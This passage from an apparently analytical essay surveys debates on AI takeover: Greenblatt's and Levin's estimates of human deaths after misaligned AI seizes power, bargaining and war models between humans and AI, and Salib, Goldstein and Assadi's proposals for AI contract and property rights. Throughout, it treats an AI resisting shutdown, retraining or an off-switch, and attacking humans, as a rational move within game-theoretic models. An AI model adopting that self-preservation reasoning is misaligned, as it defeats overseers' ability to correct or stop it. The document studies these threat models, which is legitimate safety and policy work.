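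The book's online material develops this reply. A central point of its *Resources for Chapter 5* is that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* supposes, for the sake of argument, that an AI spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, preserve the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences would also interfere, so it might edit the people it kept.

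These examples show that an AI's slight concern for people does not guarantee them a good life. They are less convincing as evidence that everyone would die, because in several of them people survive in a world they would hate. Yudkowsky and Soares often discuss whether humanity would have a good future, while Christiano's comment is mostly about whether people would survive.

### Greenblatt's estimate

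In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how likely people would be to survive a takeover. He assumes that misaligned AI systems have already seized effectively all power, and he excludes cases where they gained it through deals with humans that they mostly kept. He agrees with Soares that everyone would die if such systems had no motive to keep people alive. But he gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive. They might care a little about people, or they might expect a reward from someone else who did, such as aliens they met later.

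Greenblatt thinks a small motive to keep people alive would often be enough, because doing so would probably delay the AI systems' industrial growth by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might use the fewest resources, perhaps about a trillionth of what the AI systems would eventually have. Keeping people's bodies alive in shelters would use more, and leaving Earth's environment intact would use more still, though probably less than a billionth.

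Greenblatt estimates that a small motive, if it existed, would have around a 20% chance of failing to save people. An impatient AI might be unwilling to wait even a month, although it would also have less to gain from a takeover and more reason to accept a deal. AI systems racing one another might be unable to delay. An AI might also never act on such a low priority, as often happens in large organisations. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%. Greenblatt raises this slightly because the motive might be strong and because some AI systems might not want rapid growth.

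Greenblatt estimates that if AI takes over, there is about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He separately estimates deaths in the takeover itself and deaths caused by an AI that actively wants people dead.

| Route to mass death | Estimated deaths | Chance of extinction | Hostile to humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% | No |
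| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | 5% | Yes, as a means |
| A wish to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% | Yes, usually as an end |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die from all causes, which adds 0.75 × 0.35, or about 26%. The expected death toll is therefore about 50% of humanity, averaged over outcomes that range from hardly any deaths to extinction.

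These estimates are Greenblatt's own judgements, not based on measurements, and he calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. The result also depends heavily on the first estimate, an 85% chance that an AI would care even a little. One reader who found his reasoning sensible could not put that chance above 10 to 15%, which would lower the chance that a small motive saves people from industrial growth from about 70% to about 10%.

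Greenblatt's largest single cause of extinction involves no hostility, but his calculation starts after an AI has seized power over humanity, which is a hostile act because it means subduing people. To destroy humanity without any hostility, an AI would have to get that power another way. For example, people might hand over one decision after another, as in the passage by Kaczynski that Joy quoted.

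### Slight concern and a slight share

Greenblatt's argument assumes that an AI that cares slightly about people will spend a small share of its resources on them, but such an AI might spend nothing on them. Someone who would pay £50 to hear a concert and £1 to hear a lecture on the same evening will spend the whole evening at the concert. A billionth of the reachable universe could contain many galaxies, each with billions of stars. An AI that valued humanity as much as it valued one star would prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but it would not give up a galaxy to save them.

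An AI's slight concern for people could protect them only if it did not weaken as the AI stood to gain more from harming them. Many people have motives like this. A landowner who would not kill the people of a village to gain a field would probably not do it to gain a province either, because he does not decide by weighing the land against the villagers. An AI trained on human writing might acquire the same kind of restraint. But an AI that cared only about the final state of the universe would have no special reason to spare anyone already living in it.

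### Levin's expectation that humans would fight

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, doubts that billions of people would die passively while machines spread around them. He argues that people would resist desperately if the oceans were about to boil. Either they would beat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. Billions would die as a side effect while others survived only if the AI cared enough to disarm people gently, which would probably take more resources, but too little to mind killing most of them afterwards.

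Levin therefore expects either few people or almost everyone to die. He compares this to airline accidents, most of which kill nobody, though roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Defences can also fail abruptly. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until patients overwhelm them, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it loses. Levin also expects some misaligned systems to behave irrationally and to kill people even when doing so greatly harms the systems themselves.

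Levin puts the overall odds at 29% for extinction or a few survivors in zoo-like conditions, 8% for the deaths of between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% for a toll below 1%. These odds include futures in which no AI takes over. If one does, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. Both sets of figures are personal judgements.

In Levin's account, an AI that began with no interest in people could become hostile because they stood in its way. This argument is most convincing for an AI that humans could still hurt. Christiano argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI with overwhelming power could keep people from fighting back without killing them, if it had any reason to do so.

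### Races among AI systems

Pausing for a month to spare humanity would set AI systems as a whole back very little, but it could be ruinous for a single AI competing with others. Suppose two AI systems each control half of all industry and double their factories every month. If one pauses for a month to move people into shelters while the other keeps building, the one that pauses falls to a third of the total. If factories double every week, it falls to about 5%. If both paused for the month, each would keep its half, and together they would lose only about one part in 60 billion of what they could eventually reach.

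This is why Greenblatt makes an exception for an industrial race. Both systems might sincerely prefer people to survive and still kill them, because each would risk falling behind if it waited. The systems would be competing with each other, and humans would die as bystanders. Christiano thought that conflict among powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares gave it less weight because he expected one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly enough to keep any struggle over resources short.

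Greenblatt's exception applies only if the competing systems cannot coordinate. Two AI systems could agree to pause together if each could check that the other had stopped. But coordination would not necessarily help people. One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that AI systems could also agree to divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. If only some systems wanted rapid growth, the others would have to bargain with them or fight them to prevent it.

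## The view that rivals prefer a bargain to war, and why this one might fail

Fighting uses up some of what both rivals want, so theorists of war think that war needs more explanation than peace does. Goldstein applies their explanations to AI systems about as powerful as humans. He worries that humans and AI systems might lack what helps human rivals reach and keep a bargain, such as a shared view of who would win.

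### Fearon's puzzle

The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that wanting the same thing does not by itself explain why rivals fight. Two countries that want the same province could divide it, or one could pay the other to give it up. Either arrangement would save the lives and money they would lose in a war. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of mathematical work on the subject, gives the example of Carthage, which avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents.

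Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a share *d* of it. On average, war gives A *p*(1 − *d*) and gives B (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Neither side will accept less than that in a deal, so A's share, *x*, must satisfy

*p*(1 − *d*) ≤ *x* ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is always *d*, the share of the total that war would destroy, because a bargain leaves that share for the two sides to divide. If A has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the total, each side expects 0.4 of the total from war, so both prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

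If A's chance of winning rises to 90%, the range moves to between 0.72 and 0.92 but stays just as wide. An AI that became as strong as humanity could therefore demand a larger share, but it would have no more reason to fight than before, as long as both sides knew how strong it was and trusted each other to keep the deal.

The model also assumes the parties can divide what they want. Baliga and Sjöström mention disputes over sacred places, in which neither side will accept anything short of complete victory. Fearon doubted that such cases explain many wars, because a side that gives way on one issue can get something in return on another. Electricity and computing power are easy to divide, but an off-switch is harder because it either works or doesn't.

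Rational parties can still end up at war in two ways. They may disagree about how strong each side is, with each having a motive to mislead the other, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein thinks both problems would be unusually severe between humans and AI.

### Disagreement about who would win

Each side decides what to accept using its own estimate of the odds. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be A's estimate of A's chance of winning, and *p*<sub>B</sub> be B's estimate of the same thing. A demands at least *p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *d*) and B demands at least (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)(1 − *d*). If these add up to more than 1, no deal can satisfy both, and that happens when

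*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub> > *d*/(1 − *d*)

With *d* at 0.2, the limit on disagreement is 0.25. If each side gives itself a 60% chance of winning, their estimates of A's chance are 0.6 and 0.4. Each demands 0.48 of the total, so a deal is barely possible. If each gives itself 70%, each demands 0.56, and the demands add up to more than the total. The more destructive the war would be, the more the sides can disagree and still reach a deal. If war would destroy half of everything, two sides that were both certain of victory could still settle for half each.

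Goldstein lists many reasons why people would struggle to predict the outcome of a war with AI. People cannot convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of victory. No such war has happened, and its weapons might be new, since germs would not harm a computer. Engineers cannot fully read an AI's plans from its inner workings. But Goldstein recognises that uncertainty need not produce disagreement, because two equally uncertain sides might both put the odds at 50%.

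He therefore gives separate reasons to expect the estimates to differ. Humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence in different ways. Many people also assume that AI will always be a docile tool, which in effect puts humanity's chance of winning at 100%. With *d* at 0.2, people who believed this would insist on at least 0.8, and the AI would accept the remaining 0.2 only if it put its own chance of winning at 25% or less.

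Either side might also bluff. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. An AI knows whether it is strong, with a 90% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance, while humans think the two equally likely. A strong AI will not accept a share below 0.72. Humans expect 0.32 from war, so they will not give up more than 0.68, and no single division is acceptable to both humans and a strong AI. Humans could offer a larger share to any AI that said it was strong, but then a weak one would say so too. To discourage that lie, humans would have to fight at least some of the AIs that claimed to be strong. Baliga and Sjöström explain that this is why no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the parties have private information about their strength, even if a court could enforce the treaty.

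A strong AI could try to prove its strength, but some kinds of strength disappear once the other side knows about them. If an AI had found a hidden flaw in a power grid's software, demonstrating it would give engineers a chance to repair it.

Private information about how much each side dreads war is less dangerous than private information about its strength. If both sides know that each has a 50% chance of winning, an equal split leaves both better off than war would, even if neither knows how much the other dreads fighting. They may still fight if one of them risks demanding more. In the 1750s, the French and British governments both sent expeditions and built forts in the disputed Ohio valley to strengthen their claims. Baliga and Sjöström cite a historian who concluded that neither government had wanted the war that followed.

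### Shifts in power

Two sides that agree about the odds may still fight if one of them is growing stronger. Suppose humans and an AI have one unit to divide in each of two rounds. The winner of a war in the first round takes both units, minus the fifth that war destroys. Humans have an 80% chance of winning now, but only 20% if they wait until the second round.

If humans fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.28. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole unit in the first round. In the second round, war would be worth only 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, to them, so the AI need not offer them more than that. Peace therefore gives them at most 1.16, and they do better by attacking at once. The result changes if their chance of winning falls less steeply.

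| Humans' chance of winning in round two | Expected value of war in round one | Most that peace can give humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 1.16 |
| 0.35 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.40 |

The AI in the first row expects only 0.32 from this war, so it would much rather promise humans all of the first unit and half of the second, leaving them with 1.5 and itself with 0.5. But by the second round, fighting would be worth 0.64 to the AI, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.5. Humans can foresee this, so they have no reason to believe the promise.

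The example depends on how well humans would bargain once they were weak. In the second round, the AI would rather concede up to 0.36 than fight. If humans could count on getting the full 0.36, peace would give them 1.36 and they would have no reason to attack.

Baliga and Sjöström distinguish preventive wars, which aim to stop a rival from growing stronger, from preemptive wars, which aim to strike first when an attack seems close. Goldstein's examples of prevention include Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The threat of a preventive war can lead to a preemptive one, because a rising power that expects to be attacked has a reason to strike first. In the two-round example, humans commit the first hostile act.

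Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift in power towards AI. First, developers can improve AI systems fairly predictably by using more data and computing power. Second, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Third, AI systems increasingly help to improve AI, so each advance could speed up the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Sudden gains may be the most dangerous of these, since Fearon argued in a later paper that rational parties can often reach a bargain when power shifts gradually. Goldstein adds that a rapid shift leaves the weaker side little time to find allies or reach a settlement.

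Sometimes the bargain itself would shift power. A country that gives up high ground such as the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967, makes its next war harder to win. Goldstein thinks disputes over whether an AI may improve itself, or must accept an off-switch, would be of this kind. An AI that agreed to an off-switch would be at humanity's mercy in every later dispute, and humans who let it improve itself would take a similar risk.

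Paying an AI to keep the peace might have the same effect. Baliga and Sjöström call this problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to stop attacking and so gave them the means to attack again. Paying an AI in computing power would likewise make it stronger. A series of small payments, each in return for a short truce, can sometimes avoid the trap if wealth adds to strength only gradually.

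### How fast AI is improving

Evidence published in November 2026 suggests that part of the shift may be speeding up. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of a text, and the model's "loss" measures how badly it does so. OpenAI released its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the probability a model typically gave to the correct next fragment rose from about 37% to about 47%.

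In an analysis for METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the figures for 13 models (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and this is the kind of surprise that worries Goldstein.

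The figure of seven is uncertain. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give figures from four to ten, and that two broad indexes of AI ability show no matching break. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, which loss does not measure.

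The jump may also be a one-off. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that the delayed improvements then arrived all at once. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. If loss did not reflect most of the progress in those years, its sudden fall in 2026 may overstate how much faster progress has become.

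METR's separate study of Anthropic is more direct evidence of recursive self-improvement. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version.

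These findings make Goldstein's premise of rapid improvement more plausible, but they do not measure the chance that AI would win a war or show that AI is gaining power at humanity's expense. As long as people control the new systems, better AI strengthens its owners, including those who would have to defend against an AI that escaped control. The two-round example applies only if AI becomes a party with its own goals and the power to act on them.

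### Missing focal points

Even enemies at war often observe limits, such as sparing prisoners, avoiding poison gas or confining the fighting to one region. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as an assurance game.

| | Column: total war | Column: limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Row: limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Row expects to do better by limiting the war only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that Column will do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies who cannot negotiate may still settle on the same limit if it is a focal point, a solution that each expects the other to choose. For example, two people who will win a prize if they name the same positive number without talking tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline can be a focal point because an army that stops there makes its limit obvious,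 unlike one that stops halfway across a plain.

Many of these limits work because they apply to both sides. One country spares the other's cities partly so that its own will be spared. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare in return. Any AI might take part in the fighting. Without similar targets, humans would find it hard to retaliate in kind. Some data centres are also inside human cities, so people might be unable to attack AI systems without killing their own neighbours.

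AI systems trained on human writing would at least know which limits people regard as obvious, and would probably choose 1 in the number game too. But an AI could know about a rule against bombing cities without having a city of its own to lose. Computing clusters or stored copies of an AI might become the equivalent of cities if both sides came to see them that way.

Without focal points, a war could be far more destructive, but in Fearon's model that gives both sides a stronger reason to avoid it. Goldstein's payoffs for limited war match a fight between equals that destroys a fifth of the total, while his payoffs for total war match one that destroys four fifths. If both sides knew that any war would become total, the bargaining range would be 0.8 wide instead of 0.2. In the two-round example, an immediate attack would then be worth only 0.32 to humans, less than peace. The prospect of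 total war has this effect only if both sides foresee the destruction and neither thinks it can avoid it by striking first.

### Fear, haste and scapegoats

In the bargaining model, both sides are calm and rational, but Goldstein also describes less calculated causes of war. AI systems may act so quickly that people have to respond before they understand what has happened. Ethnic groups that have lived together peacefully sometimes turn to violence when one starts to fear for its status or survival, and a rapid rise in AI abilities might frighten people in the same way. Politicians might also start a conflict with AI to distract voters from other troubles, which would appeal to workers who had lost their jobs to AI. Some scholars think Argentina's rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 to create such a distraction.

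A fight of this kind becomes a war only if AI systems can act together. Goldstein imagines them first going on strike at companies that use AI labour, then pooling money for research, and later setting up forces to protect one another. They would not need a state to fight a war, since most wars today are civil wars. He thinks AI systems might first start fighting inside a country whose government is too weak to stop them.

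### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreement about the odds, Goldstein recommends better tests of military ability, more research into how AI systems reach their decisions, war games that include AI, and AI systems that weigh evidence the way people do. Better tests would help only one side unless the AI could also judge humanity's strength accurately.

His remedy for shifts in power is to limit how quickly AI improves and to restrict the use of AI to improve AI. In the two-round example, a limit that kept humans' later chance of winning above 35% would remove their reason to attack. OpenAI has proposed something similar, though its aim is monitoring and control. It wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that none will cross until they have reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

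Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the effort on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's own loss curve. He also warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so a model could become much more capable without crossing a limit based on loss alone. Losses are also hard to compare between companies, which test on different data and split text into fragments differently. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model directly with OpenAI's only because OpenAI let it use the same test and both companies split text the same way.

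Goldstein's proposals for supplying focal points are stranger. Developers could keep military and civilian AI systems clearly separate or give AI systems bodies. Governments could publish a list pairing each human city with a computing cluster they would destroy if that city were destroyed, an idea Goldstein takes from the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 writing on nuclear war. Governments could also give AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that any conflict could stop at a border.

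Other proposals would give AI systems more to gain from peace. Goldstein suggests granting them contract and property rights, to encourage trade, and a place in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic AI state. He bases the political proposal on the finding that democracies almost never go to war with one another. Applying that finding to AI is a large extrapolation, because an AI that could copy itself a million times before an election would make one vote per citizen unworkable.

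Some of the remedies conflict. Goldstein wants AI systems to think more like people, so that the two sides agree about each side's odds of winning a war, but he also wants AI systems to think very differently from one another, so that they struggle to unite against humanity. Giving AI systems a territory would create a border, but it would also give them a base for growing stronger, much as Ethelred's payments strengthened the Vikings.

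### Bargaining with a much stronger AI

Goldstein limits his argument to AI of broadly human power, and the formula for the bargaining range shows why. Suppose an AI has a 99.9% chance of winning a war that would destroy 0.1% of what is at stake. Both sides would still prefer some bargains to war, but only those that give humans between about 0.1% and 0.2% of the total. As the AI's chance of winning approaches certainty and the cost of war approaches zero, the most that humans can demand also approaches zero.

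One reader of Goldstein's paper objected that its approach treats AI as something people can negotiate with, when the danger may be more like a hurricane or an approaching asteroid. An AI, unlike a hurricane, could have goals and understand an offer, but negotiating with it would be just as useless if it neither needed anything from people nor feared them. Another reader doubted that the range of human-level power is wide. If AI systems passed through it in a few months, any bargain made then would have to survive an enormous shift in power almost immediately.

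A bargain might also leave people badly off. If the AI were certain to win, humans could demand at most *d*, the amount it would lose by defeating them. Optimists reply that even a tiny share could be enough if AI made the world much richer. If the economy doubled 13 or 14 times, 0.01% of it would be about as large as the whole economy is today. But people would have to survive until then. Housing everyone as densely as in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take more than 4% of the world's land, and farms now occupy about another third. A settlement that gave people 0.01% of today's resources would starve most of them.

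How much an AI would concede depends on what it wants and how soon. Christiano estimated that a patient AI would lose no more than about a billionth of its eventual resources by sparing humanity. If he is right, such an AI could do better with a deal in which everyone lived than with a war that reduced those resources by even a millionth. An AI that valued early growth more highly, or was racing other systems, would concede less.

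People could seek better terms by making war more damaging to the AI, for example with a device that would automatically destroy valuable machinery if the AI attacked. The device could also punish the AI for breaking an agreement. But to deter a widely dispersed AI, it would have to threaten more than the AI could easily replace. The AI might also learn to disable the device, and a false alarm could set it off.

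Any of these bargains could leave people worse off than they are now. In the second round of the two-round example, when the AI is already stronger, a peaceful settlement gives humans between 0.16 and 0.36 of the total. Even someone confident that a misaligned AI would rather bargain than fight could still have a good reason not to build it.

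## The view that trade and shared law can keep the peace

Humans and AI systems might fight even if both preferred a deal, because neither could trust the other to keep it. Strangers who trade face the same problem on a smaller scale, and they solve it with contracts, property and courts. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein propose giving AI systems access to these institutions. They expect peace to last because each side would lose more by ending trade than it could gain by attacking. The economist Robin Hanson and the writer Guive Assadi go further and argue that shared law could protect even people who had nothing left to sell.

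### Why attacking pays under present law

An AI is currently the property of the company that made it, which may copy, retrain or delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, when a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The owner has good reason to replace the AI, which therefore has reason to resist. If it does, the police and perhaps the army will side with the owner. The company keeps the profit from a shutdown but shares the danger with everyone else the AI might fight.

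In this game, humans and an AI can each attack the other or ignore it. An attack is any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so switching an AI off or retraining it counts as an attack. If both sides ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma multiplied by a thousand, so each side again does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get a total of 2,000, when they could have had 6,000 by ignoring each other.

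The result depends heavily on the assumption that attacking is much better than defending. If the victim of a lone attack could hit back hard enough to bring the attacker's payoff below 3,000, the two sides would be in an assurance game from the start.

Punishment such as a fine or a prison sentence would not deter the AI in this game, because it already expects humans to delete it if they can. Salib and Goldstein therefore look for rights that would give it something to lose.

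### Why a right not to be deleted is too weak

The obvious right to give an AI is the right not to be deleted or given new goals. Humans could still exploit the AI, as Salib and Goldstein put it, by making it work for them all day, but the threat of legal penalties would make them treat it somewhat better. In their example, this moves 1,500 of the payoff from humans to the AI. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff.

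| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

An exploited AI now does better by obeying, and humans do better by exploiting an obedient AI than by leaving it alone. The result is peace, but if people became kinder and stopped exploiting the AI, it would do better by attacking them.

This peace is also fragile. The right has to give the AI more than 1,000, or it will attack, and it has to leave humans with more than 3,000, or they will stop exploiting the AI. It can do both only if a lone attack is worth more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein try 3,999 and conclude that no version of the right would then produce a safe equilibrium. They are correct, but a generous right could still make attacks less frequent. If it gave the AI 1,500 of the 3,999, each side's best choice would depend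 on the other's, and in the only equilibrium the AI would attack about a third of the time instead of always.

The AI would also have little reason to trust humans to uphold the right. The right is roughly zero-sum, so humans would always be tempted to repeal it. An AI that expected repeal would be back in the original game and would attack. If the AI was also growing stronger, humans would have a further reason to break their word while they still could.

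### How small contracts change the game

A contract can leave both sides better off. Suppose a seller has goods worth 1 to her, and a buyer who values them at 6 offers to pay 3. If both keep their word, each ends up with 3. But without a court, either could cheat and end up with 5 while the other got nothing, so they don't trade and are left with 1 each. If a court makes cheats pay damages and costs, cheating yields only 2. Each side then does better by keeping its word, so the trade goes ahead.

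Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because a breach might leave no court to hear the case. But they could sign ordinary contracts, which a court could enforce against either side. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. The AI would also need the right to own property, so that others could not take its earnings, and the right to sue people who damaged it, so that they could not extort good terms by threatening damage. Corporations already have all these rights without being human. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to privacy, or to improve or copy themselves without oversight, because each of these rights would make them harder to assess or help them gain power faster.

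Adding these contracts creates a new game in which either side can trade or attack in each round. Honest trade brings each side 3 and leads to another round. An attack ends the game. Three is far less than 5,000, but trade can go on indefinitely, whereas a side can seize everything only once.

### Whether the gains from trade add up

At 3 per exchange, 1,667 exchanges bring each side 5,001, so Salib and Goldstein's arithmetic is right. They ignore discounting, which means counting later gains for less than immediate ones, and say in a footnote that including it would generally just require more exchanges. With constant gains, that holds only for a very patient player. If a unit gained at the next exchange is worth δ units now, then trading forever is worth

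3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of exchanges is enough.

| Discount factor per exchange (δ) | Value of trading forever |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3,000 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 |

How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade. With one exchange a day, a factor of 0.9994 means valuing a gain next year about 20% less than a gain today. Many investors are more patient than that, but few are patient enough to value next year's gain only 0.7% less, as one exchange a month would require. The number of exchanges matters less than the value of a year's trade relative to the spoils of an attack. A player that discounts next year's gains by 10% has reason to keep the peace only if trade is worth more than 500 a year, a tenth of the spoils. Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of contracts,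 so trade on that scale is possible, but their model doesn't show that it is likely.

The chance that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. If each exchange carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of being the last, even a perfectly patient player can expect only 3,000 from trade. That risk might exist, perhaps, because people could stop being useful or the other side could attack.

The model also makes an attack less attractive by fixing the attacker's total payoff at 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. But people who have taken a vaccine keep its benefits even if they betray the AI that designed it. If attackers keep their past gains, trade discourages an attack only through the future gains they would give up, and a long history of trade is no protection in itself.

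The article's appendix works through a game of three rounds. Each round of honest trade brings 4, so peace brings 12, while attacking a peaceful partner brings 10. But an attacker that waited until the third round and kept the 8 it had already earned would finish with 18. Both sides would expect an attack in the last round, so each would have a reason to attack earlier. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that peace requires a game with no fixed end.

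Growing gains would help. If each exchange is worth a fraction *g* more than the one before, the total becomes 3/(1 − δ(1 + *g*)). With δ at 0.999, growth of 0.05% per exchange raises the total from 3,000 to almost 6,000. If the gains grow fast enough to cancel the discounting, the total has no limit.

But a growing economy also gives an attacker more to seize, and an AI that is growing stronger can expect to seize it with smaller losses. If future trade is worth 6,000 and the spoils rise from 5,000 to more than 6,000, attacking becomes the better choice. Growth therefore supports peace only if the gains from trade keep up with the gains from conquest.

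### What law does in an assurance game

Suppose trade does turn out to be worth more than 5,000 to each side. Salib and Goldstein's game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | Each gets more than 5,000 |

This is an assurance game. Peaceful trade is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack, as Salib and Goldstein accept, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. If trade is worth *V*, an AI should trade only if it thinks the probability that humans will do so is greater than

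1,000/(*V* − 4,000)

If peaceful trade were worth 5,001 to the AI, the value of 1,667 undiscounted exchanges, the AI would have to be 99.9% sure that humans would keep the peace before it chose to do the same. It would need to be 50% sure if trade were worth 6,000, and only 10% sure if trade were worth 14,000.

Salib and Goldstein argue that rational players would choose trade, partly because it is "risk dominant", meaning it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is as likely to attack as to trade. Trade is risk dominant only when its payoff is more than 6,000, the equivalent of 2,000 undiscounted exchanges. They recognise that the two sides will need more help to coordinate if the payoffs are closer together.

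Law could provide that help. Even a judge who thinks an AI's contract should be enforced will not enforce it if the law treats the AI as property. If the law changed, millions of judges, police officers and company managers would know what to do and what to expect from one another. AI systems could also learn something about human intentions from the change. People could take everything a weak AI produces, so letting it keep some of its earnings would be a sacrifice, and therefore more convincing evidence of their intentions than a promise.

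For this reason Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before any AI was strong enough to fight. They are not very worried about doing so too soon, because they expect that after a failed AI attempt to seize power, people would unite against AI systems regardless of their rights. But if people could easily suspend every AI's rights after one AI's crime, a law-abiding AI would have less reason to rely on its rights.

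### Shared property when people are no longer useful

Trade can restrain an AI only while people have something it wants, and human labour might lose its value. Hanson considered that situation in a 2009 blog post, which Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes. He compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need a population that respects their property. Hanson thought that if robots kept the peace with people through the same law they used among themselves, people's "retirement income" could buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world.

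AI systems would need a reason to keep applying that law to people. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that concern for their own property gives them one. If many AI systems owned savings, land and factories, and some of them seized everything that belongs to humans, the other owners would fear being next. Owners would invest less, there would be less to buy, and all of them would become poorer. An AI that cared nothing for people could therefore still want to protect their property, much as 49 American states have reasons not to vote to seize the wealth of the fiftieth.

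Assadi supports this with the example of Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and took farmers' produce between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80%. A civil war caused some of that fall. The Bolsheviks were also robbing the people who grew the food and ran the factories, whereas the humans in Assadi's future would produce nothing.

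Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, objected that AI systems could agree to protect every owner who does useful work and rob the rest. A useful AI would have nothing to fear from such a rule. Assadi replied that an AI may be useful today, but newer systems will eventually make it obsolete. It will then be an idle owner just like the humans, so it has good reason to oppose a rule that strips idle owners of everything.

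Filan observed that this requires AI to keep improving after it has overtaken people, and older systems to be unable to keep up. If engineers could upgrade old systems indefinitely, those systems would not have to worry about retirement. Assadi asked why engineers could not upgrade humans too. Filan thought software would be much easier to upgrade because engineers can inspect and alter it more easily than a brain. If he is right, AI systems might come to see robbing humans as a special case that does not threaten them.

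### Three other ways to divide property

Assadi considers three other rules that AI systems might adopt about who can own things. Under one, a single superintelligence owns everything. It could rob people without harming itself, because there would be no other owners to frighten. Assadi thinks this would require a very sudden leap in ability through recursive self-improvement. Whether that happens depends on a number economists call *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates without any new chips, and if it is below 1, progress dies away.

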